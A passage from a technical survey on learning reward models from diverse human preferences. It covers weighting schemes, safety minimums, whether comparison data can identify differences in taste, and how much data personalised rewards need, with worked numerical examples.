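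The rating scale also affects whether there is a dent. If the developer replaces each score with its square root, the guide and the tip each score 1.58 with equal weights, and the paragraph wins with a score of 2. Square roots make the first few points on a dimension count for more than the last few, which may be closer to what people want. But the developer then has to choose a scale as well as the weights, and users are unlikely to notice the choice of scale.

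Another option, the Chebyshev rule, is to choose the response whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both dimensions and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 5 for both the guide and the tip but 3 for the paragraph, so the rule chooses the paragraph. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, in simple simulated environments, weighted sums struggled to find solutions in dents, while the Chebyshev rule found several but missed much of the front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) finds that a smoothed version handles deep dents best, though the developer has to estimate the ideal. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other nonlinear rules that could in theory reach dents but had problems such as unstable training signals.

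Lu and colleagues instead adapt the reward during training. In one version, they multiply all rewards by a common factor, which is larger after the policy reaches a combination of scores that extends the front. In a test on math problems with weights that favored accuracy, this raised accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 percent and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens (words or word pieces). With balanced weights, accuracy fell slightly. A common factor can't change which of two responses has the higher reward, so this version wouldn't select the short paragraph. Their second version changes the weights according to which dimension has the most room for improvement.

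### Minimum levels instead of weights

An institution may find it easier to set a minimum standard for safety than to say that safety should count 1.4 times as much as helpfulness. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the developer specify how much safer the model must be than the starting model. The method then calculates the weight that meets this requirement with the least loss of helpfulness, again allowing for the usual penalty.

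For example, suppose β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce two responses, one 1 point more helpful and the other 1 point safer. Training only for helpfulness would produce the safer response 27 percent of the time. If the developer requires average safety to be 0.1 higher than in the starting model, the policy must produce the safer response 60 percent of the time, which takes a weight of about 1.4 on safety.

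When there are many possible responses, the method estimates the weight from a sample of the starting model's responses and their scores. It finds the weight first and then trains the language model once, whereas earlier methods repeatedly adjusted the weights and retrained. But the guarantee covers only average scores, so in the repotting example, a policy that alternates between the guide and the tip meets a minimum of 4 on both dimensions even though every response scores 0 on one of them.

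### Who writes the list, and how much the names overlap

A dataset's designers decide which dimensions it scores. HelpSteer's designers chose theirs after noticing inaccuracy, incoherence, oversimplification and wordiness in models trained on an earlier dataset. Their list doesn't include warmth or political slant, so no weighting can represent someone who cares mainly about those. Adding a dimension later means collecting new ratings. Rating a response on five scales also takes longer than choosing the better of two.

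A long list may also contain fewer distinct qualities than it appears to. Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with the length of the response. Wang and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. They chose the multiple so that the correlation with verbosity disappeared on a reference dataset. This prevents padding from raising every score, but it may also remove some of the credit for useful detail, because a complete answer often has to be longer.

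*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap among eleven named concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in that quality. The researchers then found the average direction in which a reward model's internal representation changed from one response to the other.

They summarized the overlap with effective rank. Singular value decomposition, which PReF also uses, splits the directions into patterns, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of each pattern's share of the total. Eleven equally large patterns would give an effective rank of 11, while two patterns with shares of 90 and 10 percent would give about 1.4 because the second adds little.

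The eleven concepts had an effective rank of only 3.48. The five concepts related to quality had a combined rank of 1.54, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. These are directions inside one reward model, so people might still distinguish the qualities when rating responses. The result also depends on which concepts are included. When the researchers kept one of the five quality concepts and added six style concepts, the new set of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19.

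Weights are misleading when dimensions overlap. Suppose a user gives equal weight to helpfulness, correctness and brevity, but the first two scores almost always move together. The quality they share then gets two thirds of the weight, and brevity gets one third. Moving weight from helpfulness to correctness would also change almost nothing, so the controls would seem broken.

### Learning the parts first and naming them later

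A rival approach learns the parts of the reward from ordinary comparisons and interprets them afterwards. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use MiCRo's mixture-of-experts design, which combines a router with a set of rewards called experts. With ordinary training, the router used all the experts almost equally and the experts behaved alike, so there were few distinct roles to name.

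The researchers kept the design and added three terms to the training objective. The first encourages the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, and the second encourages it to use all the experts about equally often across prompts. The third penalizes experts for judging pairs of responses similarly. They call the result a sparse mixture of experts.

The first test used questions about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without telling the model each question's topic. Each expert's label was the most common topic among the prompts that relied on it most. In the sparse version, 84.8 percent of an expert's top prompts matched its label, compared with 60.8 percent in the ordinary version. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9 to 70.2 percent, mainly because the router didn't always choose the best expert for a prompt.

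On a large general dataset, a language model named the 20 experts by describing the prompts that relied on them most. One expert specialized in competition math and another in summarizing text. Accuracy fell only from 84.8 to 83.8 percent.

The researchers then adapted the model to seven qualities, such as humor, scientific rigor and user-friendliness, using 50 comparisons for each. They froze the experts and changed only the router's weights. Accuracy rose 25.81 points to 72.1 percent with the sparse version, and 9.57 points to 53.5 percent with the ordinary version. Since both versions had the same design and training data, the difference comes from the added terms. Five comparisons were enough for a gain of about 14 points.

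ArmoRM, with its named dimensions, gained only 0.63 points and reached 42.9 percent. Its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven qualities, so the adaptation method may have suited it poorly. Still, the result suggests that a list of 19 named dimensions may not help a developer represent a preference that isn't on it.

The gains were much smaller in tests closer to real use. For simulated individual users, the sparse version raised accuracy by 2.47 points, while the ordinary one lowered it slightly. A policy trained on the reward adapted for creativity won 53.0 percent of comparisons against a policy trained on the unadapted reward and lost 45.5 percent.

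The experts' names also describe kinds of requests, such as math problems, rather than qualities of responses, such as brevity. The names help an auditor see which expert judged a response, but a user can't ask for shorter answers by giving more weight to the competition-math expert. An institution that wants to set a minimum level of safety would still need a score designed to measure it.

Naming a learned part by comparing it with known concepts is also difficult, because the concepts have to be measured too. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for writing examples of six concepts. The two resulting directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, so the directions were partly opposed, even though both sets of examples looked correct. The same learned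 part could therefore seem to reward repetition when compared using one set of examples and penalize it when compared using the other.

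## What comparison data can reveal about hidden differences

Types, personal rewards and user weights are useful only if a developer can learn them from people's choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely. If it isn't identifiable, populations that differ in that quantity can produce the same data, and neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm can tell them apart. A developer can learn a single shared reward from win rates alone, which any comparison data reveals, but learning mixtures or personal rewards requires additional information that many datasets don't contain.

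### Opposite tastes cancel out

Suppose half of a population likes long responses and the other half dislikes them equally strongly. Chidambaram and colleagues use a population like this for a very short proof. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Half of the people have the weights β, and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If Δ is the difference between two responses' features, the chance that a random person prefers the first response is

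½ σ(β·Δ) + ½ σ(−β·Δ) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every pair splits 50–50, however strong the tastes are. The result would be the same if people were divided over warmth instead of length, or if nobody cared about either. Anonymous comparisons can therefore hide both how much people disagree and what they disagree about.

Uneven splits cause a similar problem. Suppose 70 percent of people put a weight of 2 on length and 30 percent put a weight of −2 on it. A response that is one unit longer than another then wins 65 percent of the time. In a second population, 40 percent of people put a weight of 2 on length and 60 percent don't care about it. The longer response again wins 65 percent of the time, and the two populations' win rates also match for every other difference in length. Yet longer responses would bother 30 percent of people in the first population and nobody in the second.

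This happens in general because the logistic curve minus one half is an odd function, meaning that changing the sign of its input changes only the sign of its output. The contributions of two people with opposite tastes therefore cancel. This leaves only the antisymmetric part of the distribution of tastes, which is the surplus of people who hold each taste over people who hold its opposite. In both populations above, the surplus is 40 percentage points.

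*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person can reveal the average taste but not how widely tastes vary around it. Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with another choice curve doesn't help, because information about the spread cancels out whenever the two responses' chances of winning add up to one, which they always do.

### Noise, lasting disagreement and ties

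Saravanan and colleagues make no assumptions about features or rewards and consider one pair of responses at a time. They count a preference for response A as +1, a preference for response B as −1 and no preference as 0. If someone could answer the same question many times, their average score would be m. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ is the average of m over everyone, and measures the overall lean toward A.
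- τ is the variance of m between people, and measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the chance that a random person has no preference when asked, and measures hidden ties.

If people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose, A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous comparisons therefore reveal only μ. The data fit any α up to 1 − |μ| and, for each such α, any τ up to 1 − α − μ². A 50–50 split (μ = 0) could therefore be pure noise (τ = 0, α = 0), a lasting division (τ = 1, α = 0), universal indifference (τ = 0, α = 1) or many combinations of these.

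The ambiguity is nearly as large when one response has a clear lead. In each of these populations, A wins 70 percent of the time:

| Population | Lasting disagreement (τ) | Hidden ties (α) | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.60 | 42% | 30% |

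The last column shows what a developer gains by asking the same person twice. Someone who picks A with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Two random people disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. Subtracting the average of the first expression from the second leaves twice the variance of p. Since m = 2p − 1, the variance of m is four times the variance of p, so

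disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

In the second population, the difference is 42 points (0.42), half of 0.84. In the third, it is 12 points, half of 0.24.

Repeated questions alone can mislead, however. The third population has some lasting disagreement even though nobody in it prefers B, because people with a preference differ from people without one. A developer who allows people to abstain would see that 60 percent do so and that nobody picks B. But abstention data alone can't separate the first population from the second, so the developer needs both kinds of data to identify all three numbers.

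Noise calls for averaging, lasting disagreement calls for personalization, and ties call for a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two populations produce the same anonymous comparisons but call for different actions, any rule based on those comparisons is wrong at least half the time for one of them. In simulations built to match the theory, a rule that used only anonymous comparisons did little better than chance, and only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably chose the right action in all three cases.

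The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from reflecting the same preferences. Memory can break this assumption. If everyone in the first population remembered and repeated their first answer, disagreement within a person would fall to zero, and the developer would calculate a τ of 0.84 instead of 0. Waiting longer between questions makes people less likely to remember but also gives their tastes time to change, which makes the calculated τ too small.

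The two rates of disagreement also have to come from the same pairs of responses. In the small retest described earlier, people contradicted themselves in 32 percent of comparisons, while InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other in about 27 percent. Subtracting the first figure from the second would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

Another assumption is that people with no preference choose at random. If they tend to choose the longer response instead, their hidden ties look like a preference for length. An option to abstain solves this only if people use it as intended, and someone in a hurry might abstain to avoid reading two long answers. Even if everyone uses it as intended, α doesn't distinguish someone who finds the responses equally good from someone who can't compare them or refuses to judge.

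### Two comparisons from the same person

Asking the same person about two different pairs avoids the problem of remembered answers. Suppose each person compares a longer response with a shorter one for two prompts. In the population split 70–30 over length, 21 percent of people pick the longer response once and the shorter one once. In the population where 60 percent don't care about length, 38 percent of people split their answers this way. In both populations, 65 percent still pick the longer response in each comparison, but looking at each person's two answers together distinguishes the populations.

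This works because the product of two odd functions is even. Opposite tastes cancel when a developer looks at single answers, but they still affect the correlation between two answers from the same person. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, from an unlimited number of people, identify the entire distribution of tastes. Two comparisons per person are enough, even though a distribution has infinitely many moments, because single comparisons reveal all the odd moments, such as the mean and lopsidedness, and pairs reveal all the even ones, such as the spread.

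Extra comparisons per person still help when the number of people is limited. If each person makes four comparisons, the number of people the proof requires to estimate the fourth moment grows roughly with the square of the number of features. If each person makes only two, it grows with the 14th power.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the developer must be able to find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. That is difficult if, say, more detailed answers are almost always longer. The theorem also assumes that everyone's tastes have the same overall strength, so the comparisons can reveal what people care about but not whether some people care more than others.

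A single comparison per person can be enough if people also report whether their preference is strong. In the running example, 30 percent of people in the first population strongly prefer the shorter response, and nobody in the second does. Ge and colleagues prove that asking whether a preference exceeds a fixed threshold identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. But everyone must use the same threshold, and people may disagree about what counts as a strong preference. The developer also has to control both the size and the direction of the difference between two responses.

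### One choice among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, each one unit longer than the last. In the population split 70–30, only 12 percent of people pick the medium response, because nearly everyone prefers either longer or shorter responses. In the population where 60 percent don't care about length, 25 percent pick it.

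With three options, the chance of picking one of them is no longer an odd function plus a constant, so opposite tastes don't cancel. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 about consumers choosing products. It says that one choice per person identifies the distribution of tastes under four conditions:

1. People choose among at least three options.
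2. The distribution of tastes doesn't have extremely heavy tails. Most common distributions satisfy this condition.
3. The options' features vary freely in every direction around a common point.
4. People's tastes are unrelated to the options they see.

The last condition is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, but much less so when people write their own prompts, as users do. Programmers mostly compare code and novelists mostly compare prose, so a difference between the two groups' choices could reflect their tastes or their prompts.

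The theorem also assumes that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. A commuter who is equally happy to drive or take a red bus won't take the bus more often when the company adds an identical blue one, but the assumption implies that they will. The same problem can arise with responses, because language models often produce near-duplicates. If two of three responses are almost the same long answer, someone indifferent to length might choose the short one half the time instead of a third of the time. The developer would then wrongly infer that this person prefers short answers.

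In the experiment with simulated personalities described earlier, three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposite personalities from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both. For the third personality, which had no opposite, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 percent, but the average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses grew.

A developer can also ask each person to make many ordinary comparisons. If these cover every feature, a person's choice probabilities determine that person's weights exactly, and the developer doesn't need anyone else's answers. But this takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and a single choice gives only a rough estimate of a probability. A reward model may use thousands of features, so methods for personal rewards first reduce them to a few shared functions.

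### Recovering two types from win rates

Some methods, including MiCRo, fit several rewards to anonymous comparisons. This can work if the developer assumes there are only a few types and each follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze," and for a long time nobody knew whether win rates could identify even two types.

The number of responses matters because there must be at least as many win rates as unknowns. With n responses and two types, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates and 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 reward differences for each type, plus the share of one type. Four responses give too few win rates, 6 for 7 unknowns, while five responses give 10 for 9 unknowns.

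Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because the equations aren't linear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that with five or more responses the solution is almost always unique, apart from the order of the types. They turn the win rates into polynomial equations and use algebra software to check one numerical example with five responses. Their general theorem extends that result to nearly all rewards and shares. Each further response adds two unknown rewards, which linear equations determine.

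The exceptions have measure zero, so rewards and shares picked at random would have zero probability of producing one. The even split between opposite tastes is an exception because every reward difference for one type must be exactly the reverse of the other type's. In Zhang and colleagues' example, half of the people like responses 1 and 2 and the other half dislike both. In another population, half like response 1 and dislike response 2, and the other half feel the opposite. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so a developer who knew that someone liked response 1 still couldn't tell from these comparisons whether to show them response 2.

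Exceptions can also occur when the shares are unequal. For example, the population split 70–30 over length has the same win rates as the population where 60 percent don't care about length.

Real types are rarely exact opposites, because people usually share some preferences, and these shared preferences break the symmetry. Suppose everyone prefers accurate answers by a reward difference of 1, but half prefer a formal style by 2 and the other half prefer an informal style by 2. The accurate answer wins 73 percent of the time when both answers have the same style. It wins only 61 percent of the time when the styles differ, because for half of the people the accurate answer is in the style they like less. If nobody cared about style, it would win 73 percent of the time in both cases.

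This evidence is fragile, though, because the accurate answer might also win less often if people read less carefully when the styles differ. Saravanan and colleagues' result shows that win rates provide no information about lasting disagreement without assumptions about the choice curve, so a developer who infers types from them relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Even if that model is exactly right, types that are nearly opposite are hard to detect. For example, if two types of equal size have opposite rewards, except that the second type's are 5 percent weaker, every win rate is within 0.6 percentage points of 50 percent.

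Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers only two types and a fixed list of responses.

### Rankings with too few responses

A full ranking contains several comparisons from the same person, so it should reveal more about types than a single comparison does. Rankings are usually modeled with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. In this model, the probability that a person ranks a response first is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The person then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67. B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A-B-C has a probability of about 0.49.

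Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that even full rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can't always identify k types. Two types need at least four responses, and four are always enough. Three types need at least six.

Their proof uses people who care about only one of the responses, and it gives a simple example with three responses. Suppose everyone finds B and C equally good, so that only the position of A matters:

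| Population | Smaller type | Larger type |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of people, who rank A first 20% of the time | 80% of people, who rank A first 60% of the time |
| Second | 30% of people, who rank A first 80% of the time | 70% of people, who rank A first 40% of the time |

In both populations, A comes first 52.0 percent of the time, second 29.3 percent and last 18.7 percent. Each possible ranking has the same probability in one population as in the other, so even an infinite number of rankings couldn't tell them apart. But the first population has a minority that dislikes A and ranks it first less than a third of the time, the rate expected from someone with no preference. In the second population, both types prefer A to B and C.

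This doesn't contradict the theorem about choosing one response out of three. That theorem lets the features vary, so people see many different sets of three, while here everyone ranks the same three responses.

The limit affects a well-known analysis of an Irish election. Gormley and Murphy (2008) divided voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well, because guaranteeing a unique set of four blocs requires at least eight candidates. They don't show that such an alternative exists for this election.

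Failures to identify the types become rare as the number of responses grows. Zhao and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptions of measure zero, six responses are enough to identify two types, eight are enough for up to six, and ten are enough for up to 24.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that several kinds of partial ranking also identify two types, so people don't have to rank every response. With at least four responses in total, developers can ask people for their top three in order, ask some people for their top two and others for ordinary comparisons, or ask for the best response out of sets of two, three and four. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so their rankings contained information about types that a developer would lose by storing the rankings as separate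 anonymous comparisons.

### Why the shared parts have no meaning of their own

A record of who made each choice can make personal rewards identifiable, but not the parts from which a developer builds them. As described earlier, replacing detail and warmth with their sum and difference leaves Maya's rewards unchanged. The same is true of any reversible transformation. Write the reward basis as a matrix V, with one column for each shared function, and a person's weights as w. Their reward depends only on the product Vw. For any invertible matrix R,

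(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

so transforming the functions by R and the weights by R⁻¹ changes no prediction. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that a single column has no meaning of its own. By choosing R, a developer could make a column look as similar or dissimilar to a concept such as fluency as they liked.

The weights are equally arbitrary. Here are the same three users described in two ways:

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Weight on detail plus warmth | Weight on detail minus warmth |
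|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lena | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

With the original functions, Maya and Tom have different weights on both. With the new ones, all three users have the same weight on the first function and differ only on the second. The two descriptions are equally correct. Maya's total reward is the same in both, as is the difference between her reward and Tom's, which is 0.6 × (detail − warmth). Choices can identify these quantities if the comparisons cover enough different responses.

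LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which excludes many transformations but not all. For example, a developer could use Maya's reward as the first shared function and Tom's as the second. Maya's weights would then be 1 and 0, Tom's 0 and 1, and Lena's 0.5 and 0.5. These weights satisfy the rule and give everyone the same rewards as before.

A developer who wants to know what people disagree about should look at each person's total reward. Eldagla and colleagues subtract the population's shared reward from each person's reward and find the main directions in which the remainders vary. These directions don't depend on the arbitrary choice of basis, but adding people with unusual tastes to the sample could change them.

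### What names can and can't fix

Named dimensions remove much of this ambiguity. If one score comes from ratings of detail and another from ratings of warmth, a developer can't replace them with their sum and difference without contradicting the ratings. A user's weight of 0.8 on detail then has a definite meaning, at least relative to that score's scale.

A developer can infer from choices how much weight a user gives to each value only if the scores for those values vary separately. If helpfulness and correctness always move together, the developer can't tell how the user divides weight between them, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. The developer needs pairs in which the two scores don't move together, for example because one answer is correct but no use to the person who asked.

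Naming learned functions afterwards doesn't give them a fixed meaning. GPT-4 labeled one of PReF's directions "Informal vs. Formal," but the method had selected that direction, and another basis with identical predictions could have produced different labels. It is safer to name something that doesn't depend on the basis, such as the difference between two people's rewards.

The direction behind each name also depends on the examples used to define it. Two language models wrote examples of the same six concepts, and the resulting directions often differed. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether this was just noise by splitting each model's examples in half. The two halves gave directions with a similarity of at least 0.85 for every concept, so each model's examples were consistent. Between the two models, similarity was high for creativity (0.95) and formatting (0.93) but lower for confidence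 (0.76).

These differences are large compared with the effects researchers want to interpret. The reward shared by a population resembled seven of eleven named concepts more than chance would predict, but its similarity to a concept was typically only 0.03 to 0.08. When the second language model wrote the examples, the link to diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples or averaging over several models.

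## How much data each approach needs

Even when unlimited data would reveal people's differences, developers have limited budgets and users have limited patience. A method's data needs depend on how many annotators take part in training, how many comparisons each annotator makes, and how many comparisons each new user of the finished system must make. The last number is zero for a shared reward, but a personal reward learned from choices requires every user to make some comparisons before getting any benefit.

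The amount of data reported for a method may include only what is needed from each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, advertise learning a personal reward from ten answers, but they first learned the shared functions from thousands of simulated choices in one test and about 110,000 in another.

### What the experiments used

These are the main experiments on personal rewards by Barreto and colleagues, Bose and colleagues (LoRe) and Shenfeld and colleagues (PReF):

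| Method and test | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator | Comparisons from each new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's reward features | Varied, simulated | Varied, from 60,829 response pairs | 10 to 50, usually 30 (simulated) |
| LoRe, invented tastes | 1,000 simulated | 45 | 9 (simulated) |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 real | 100 or 150 | 50 (real) |
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 real | About 4 | About 4 (real) |
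| PReF, invented traits | 84 simulated | 100 | 5 to 20 (simulated) |
| PReF, PRISM profiles | 1,500 simulated | About 75 | 5 to 40 (simulated) |
| PReF, volunteers | Same 84 simulated | 100 | 15 (28 real people) |
| Separate reward for each user | None | None | More than 500 (simulated) |

PReF's totals of 84 and 1,500 include the fifth of users the researchers held back for testing. LoRe's totals exclude the data used to train the reward model it starts from. In its two tests on real people, LoRe learned its shared functions from only 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, but that reward model had already learned a lot about what makes a good response.

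The figures for simulated users are probably too low for real ones. The simulated users in the DeepMind tests never contradicted themselves, and LoRe's compared their favorite of eight responses with their least favorite, an unusually clear choice. In the small retest described earlier, real people were only about as consistent as someone who picks the response they like better 80 percent of the time. An answer with that error rate carries at most 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an error-free answer. By this rough measure, 30 error-free answers carry as much information as about 108 real ones.

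Methods also differ in how well they use extra answers. Barreto and colleagues' method predicted about 70 percent of simulated choices with ten comparisons from each new user. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both much older than today's models, did no better than chance with the same ten examples in their prompts. In PReF's test with invented traits, PAL's responses beat the original model's 56 percent of the time after five answers and only 61 percent after 20.

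A mixture can need less data from a new user, because it only has to identify the user's type. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the longer response 80 percent of the time while the other picks it 20 percent of the time. Nine comparisons per user are then enough to assign 98 percent of users to the correct type. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, the same accuracy takes about 100 comparisons, although mistakes also matter less because the types are more alike. Training is the greater difficulty, because each type's reward depends mostly on data from its own members. If a type makes up 5 percent of 1,000 annotators, 50 people have to supply most of the data for its reward.

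### More annotators or more comparisons?

A developer who can afford more training data can hire more annotators or ask the same ones for more comparisons. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two. It limits how far a model's average error on the training data can differ from its average error over the whole population. For a fixed model, with m annotators who each make n comparisons, the gap is at most

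(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

W measures how much the error varies between comparisons by the same person, and B measures how much people's average errors differ from each other. The error runs from 0 to 1, and g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. Here are some values for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Largest likely gap |
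|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same people barely reduces the gap, because n divides only W. Even if 100 annotators each made infinitely many comparisons, the gap would be 0.042, because extra answers help us learn about those 100 people but not how typical they are. Recruiting ten times as many annotators cuts the gap by about three quarters.

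For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a different randomly drawn annotator. But one ordinary comparison per person can't reveal how widely tastes vary, so this would be a bad way to collect data for learning personal rewards. The bound describes how reliable the training error is, and that error can be reliable even if the model has learned nothing about individuals. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the user weights as part of the model. Each annotator then has to supply enough comparisons to fit the weights and at least one more to test them. If the system will ask new users for 30 comparisons, each annotator has to supply at least 31.

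Recruitment costs are another reason to ask each person for more than one comparison. If finding and training an annotator costs as much as c comparisons, the best number of comparisons per annotator is roughly √(cW/B) when there are many annotators. With the values above and c = 25, this gives ten comparisons per annotator.

A second bound covers choosing the best model from a class, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models in that class. A class that can treat users differently is larger, so if everyone agrees, personalization requires more data and gains nothing. If people disagree, the larger class contains a better model, which may be worth the extra data.

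Both bounds assume that annotators are a random sample of future users. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give the example of a developer who collects feedback from college students and then releases the model to preschool children. Collecting feedback from more students wouldn't fix this mismatch. Their method predicts a person's reward from known facts, such as age and education, so it needs no comparisons from new users.

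The most general version of the method has a weight for every combination of a fact about a person and a response feature. With 100 facts and 4,096 features, it has 409,600 weights. If the facts affect preferences through only five shared patterns, (100 + 4,096) × 5 = 20,980 numbers are enough. The method's guarantee depends on the ratio of this count to the number of comparisons, so the version with five patterns needs about 20 times fewer comparisons for the same guarantee. But the method can't distinguish between two people with the same recorded facts.

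### Annotators who differ in the right ways

More annotators also help little if their choices all reveal the same thing. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning from its users' choices, where each user's reward combines shared functions using that user's own weights. A user's regret is the reward they lose when the response the system ranks highest isn't the best one for them. Learning is efficient if total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Kang proves that this is possible exactly when users' weights span the reward directions that can change which response is best. Otherwise, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

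With two shared functions, the weights of two users span both directions unless one user's weights are a multiple of the other's. Here are three populations of two users each:

| Population | First user's weights on detail and warmth | Second user's weights | What their choices can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about warmth | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | Detail only |
| Both care equally about warmth | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Detail and warmth |
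| Both have the same priorities | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | Only the sum of detail and warmth |

In the first two populations, people differ only in how much they value detail. Nobody in the first cares about warmth, so no number of choices can teach the developer how to score it. In the second, subtracting the first user's reward from the second user's leaves detail, and subtracting detail from the first user's reward leaves warmth. So a developer can learn to score warmth even when people agree about it, but only if some of them care about it.

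The claim that diversity is necessary may have less force than it appears to, because it is hard to see how a group of users could fail to be diverse enough under Kang's assumptions. Kang considers a fixed group and assumes that each user's best response beats the next best by at least some minimum margin. If nobody in the group cares about warmth, a mistake about warmth can't change anyone's best response, and if someone does care, their choices reveal the mistake. Kang also doesn't list diversity as an assumption of the result for a fixed dataset, which is that, once there is enough data, each further tenfold cut in expected regret takes the same number of extra comparisons.

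Annotator diversity matters more for new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover. Someone who cares only about warmth would get a useless reward from functions learned in the first population, however many questions they answered. A developer can check whether the annotators' fitted weights vary in several directions, and can recruit people with different priorities if the weights don't.

Efficient learning in Kang's sense can still take a lot of data. The main simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users and ten shared functions, or 40,000 rounds per user. Most of the regret came early, but real users would give up long before 40,000 rounds.

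### Choosing what to ask a new user

A developer can ask new users fewer questions by choosing each one in light of their earlier answers. Shenfeld and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Ask the user to compare a random pair of responses.
2. Fit the user's weights to all their answers so far by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Find the combination of weights about which the answers provide the least information.
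4. Generate two responses that differ mainly in that combination, ask the user to compare them, and go back to step 2.

For step 3, each earlier comparison adds p(1 − p) × d² to the information about a weight, where d is the difference between the two responses on that weight's shared function and p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first response. The penalty adds a small constant to this information. With several functions, the information is a matrix that also covers combinations of weights.

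Suppose a user has compared four pairs that differ by 1 in detail and not at all in warmth, and the model gives each choice a probability of about 50 percent. With a penalty of 0.1, the information is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1 for detail and 0.1 for warmth. Uncertainty is proportional to one divided by the square root of the information, so it is 0.95 for detail and 3.2 for warmth. The method selects a question about warmth next, because it would reduce the uncertainty about warmth to 1.7, while a fifth question about detail would reduce the uncertainty about detail only to 0.86.

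An answer that the model could already predict with 95 percent confidence adds only about a fifth as much information as one it gave even odds. Random questions waste many of the user's answers because the answers are predictable or the questions retest qualities that the model has already estimated well. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 questions chosen to avoid this waste worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They chose the 15 training questions for each of their volunteers the same way.

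The amount of data needed also depends on the number of shared functions, because each one adds a weight to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest checking how much more of the training data each additional function explains, and stopping where the gains level off.

Adaptive questions can't make up for missing functions, however. If no shared function measures humor, the method won't select questions to test for it, and an answer that depends on humor will look like noise or a preference for something else. The method also needs to generate pairs of responses that differ in the chosen way, and these may be less natural than the responses people normally see.

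### The price of asking twice

A dataset needs repeated comparisons and an option to abstain to distinguish between noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties, and ordinary datasets don't have these. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many repeats are enough for their rule to choose correctly between averaging out noise, personalizing, and asking a better question.

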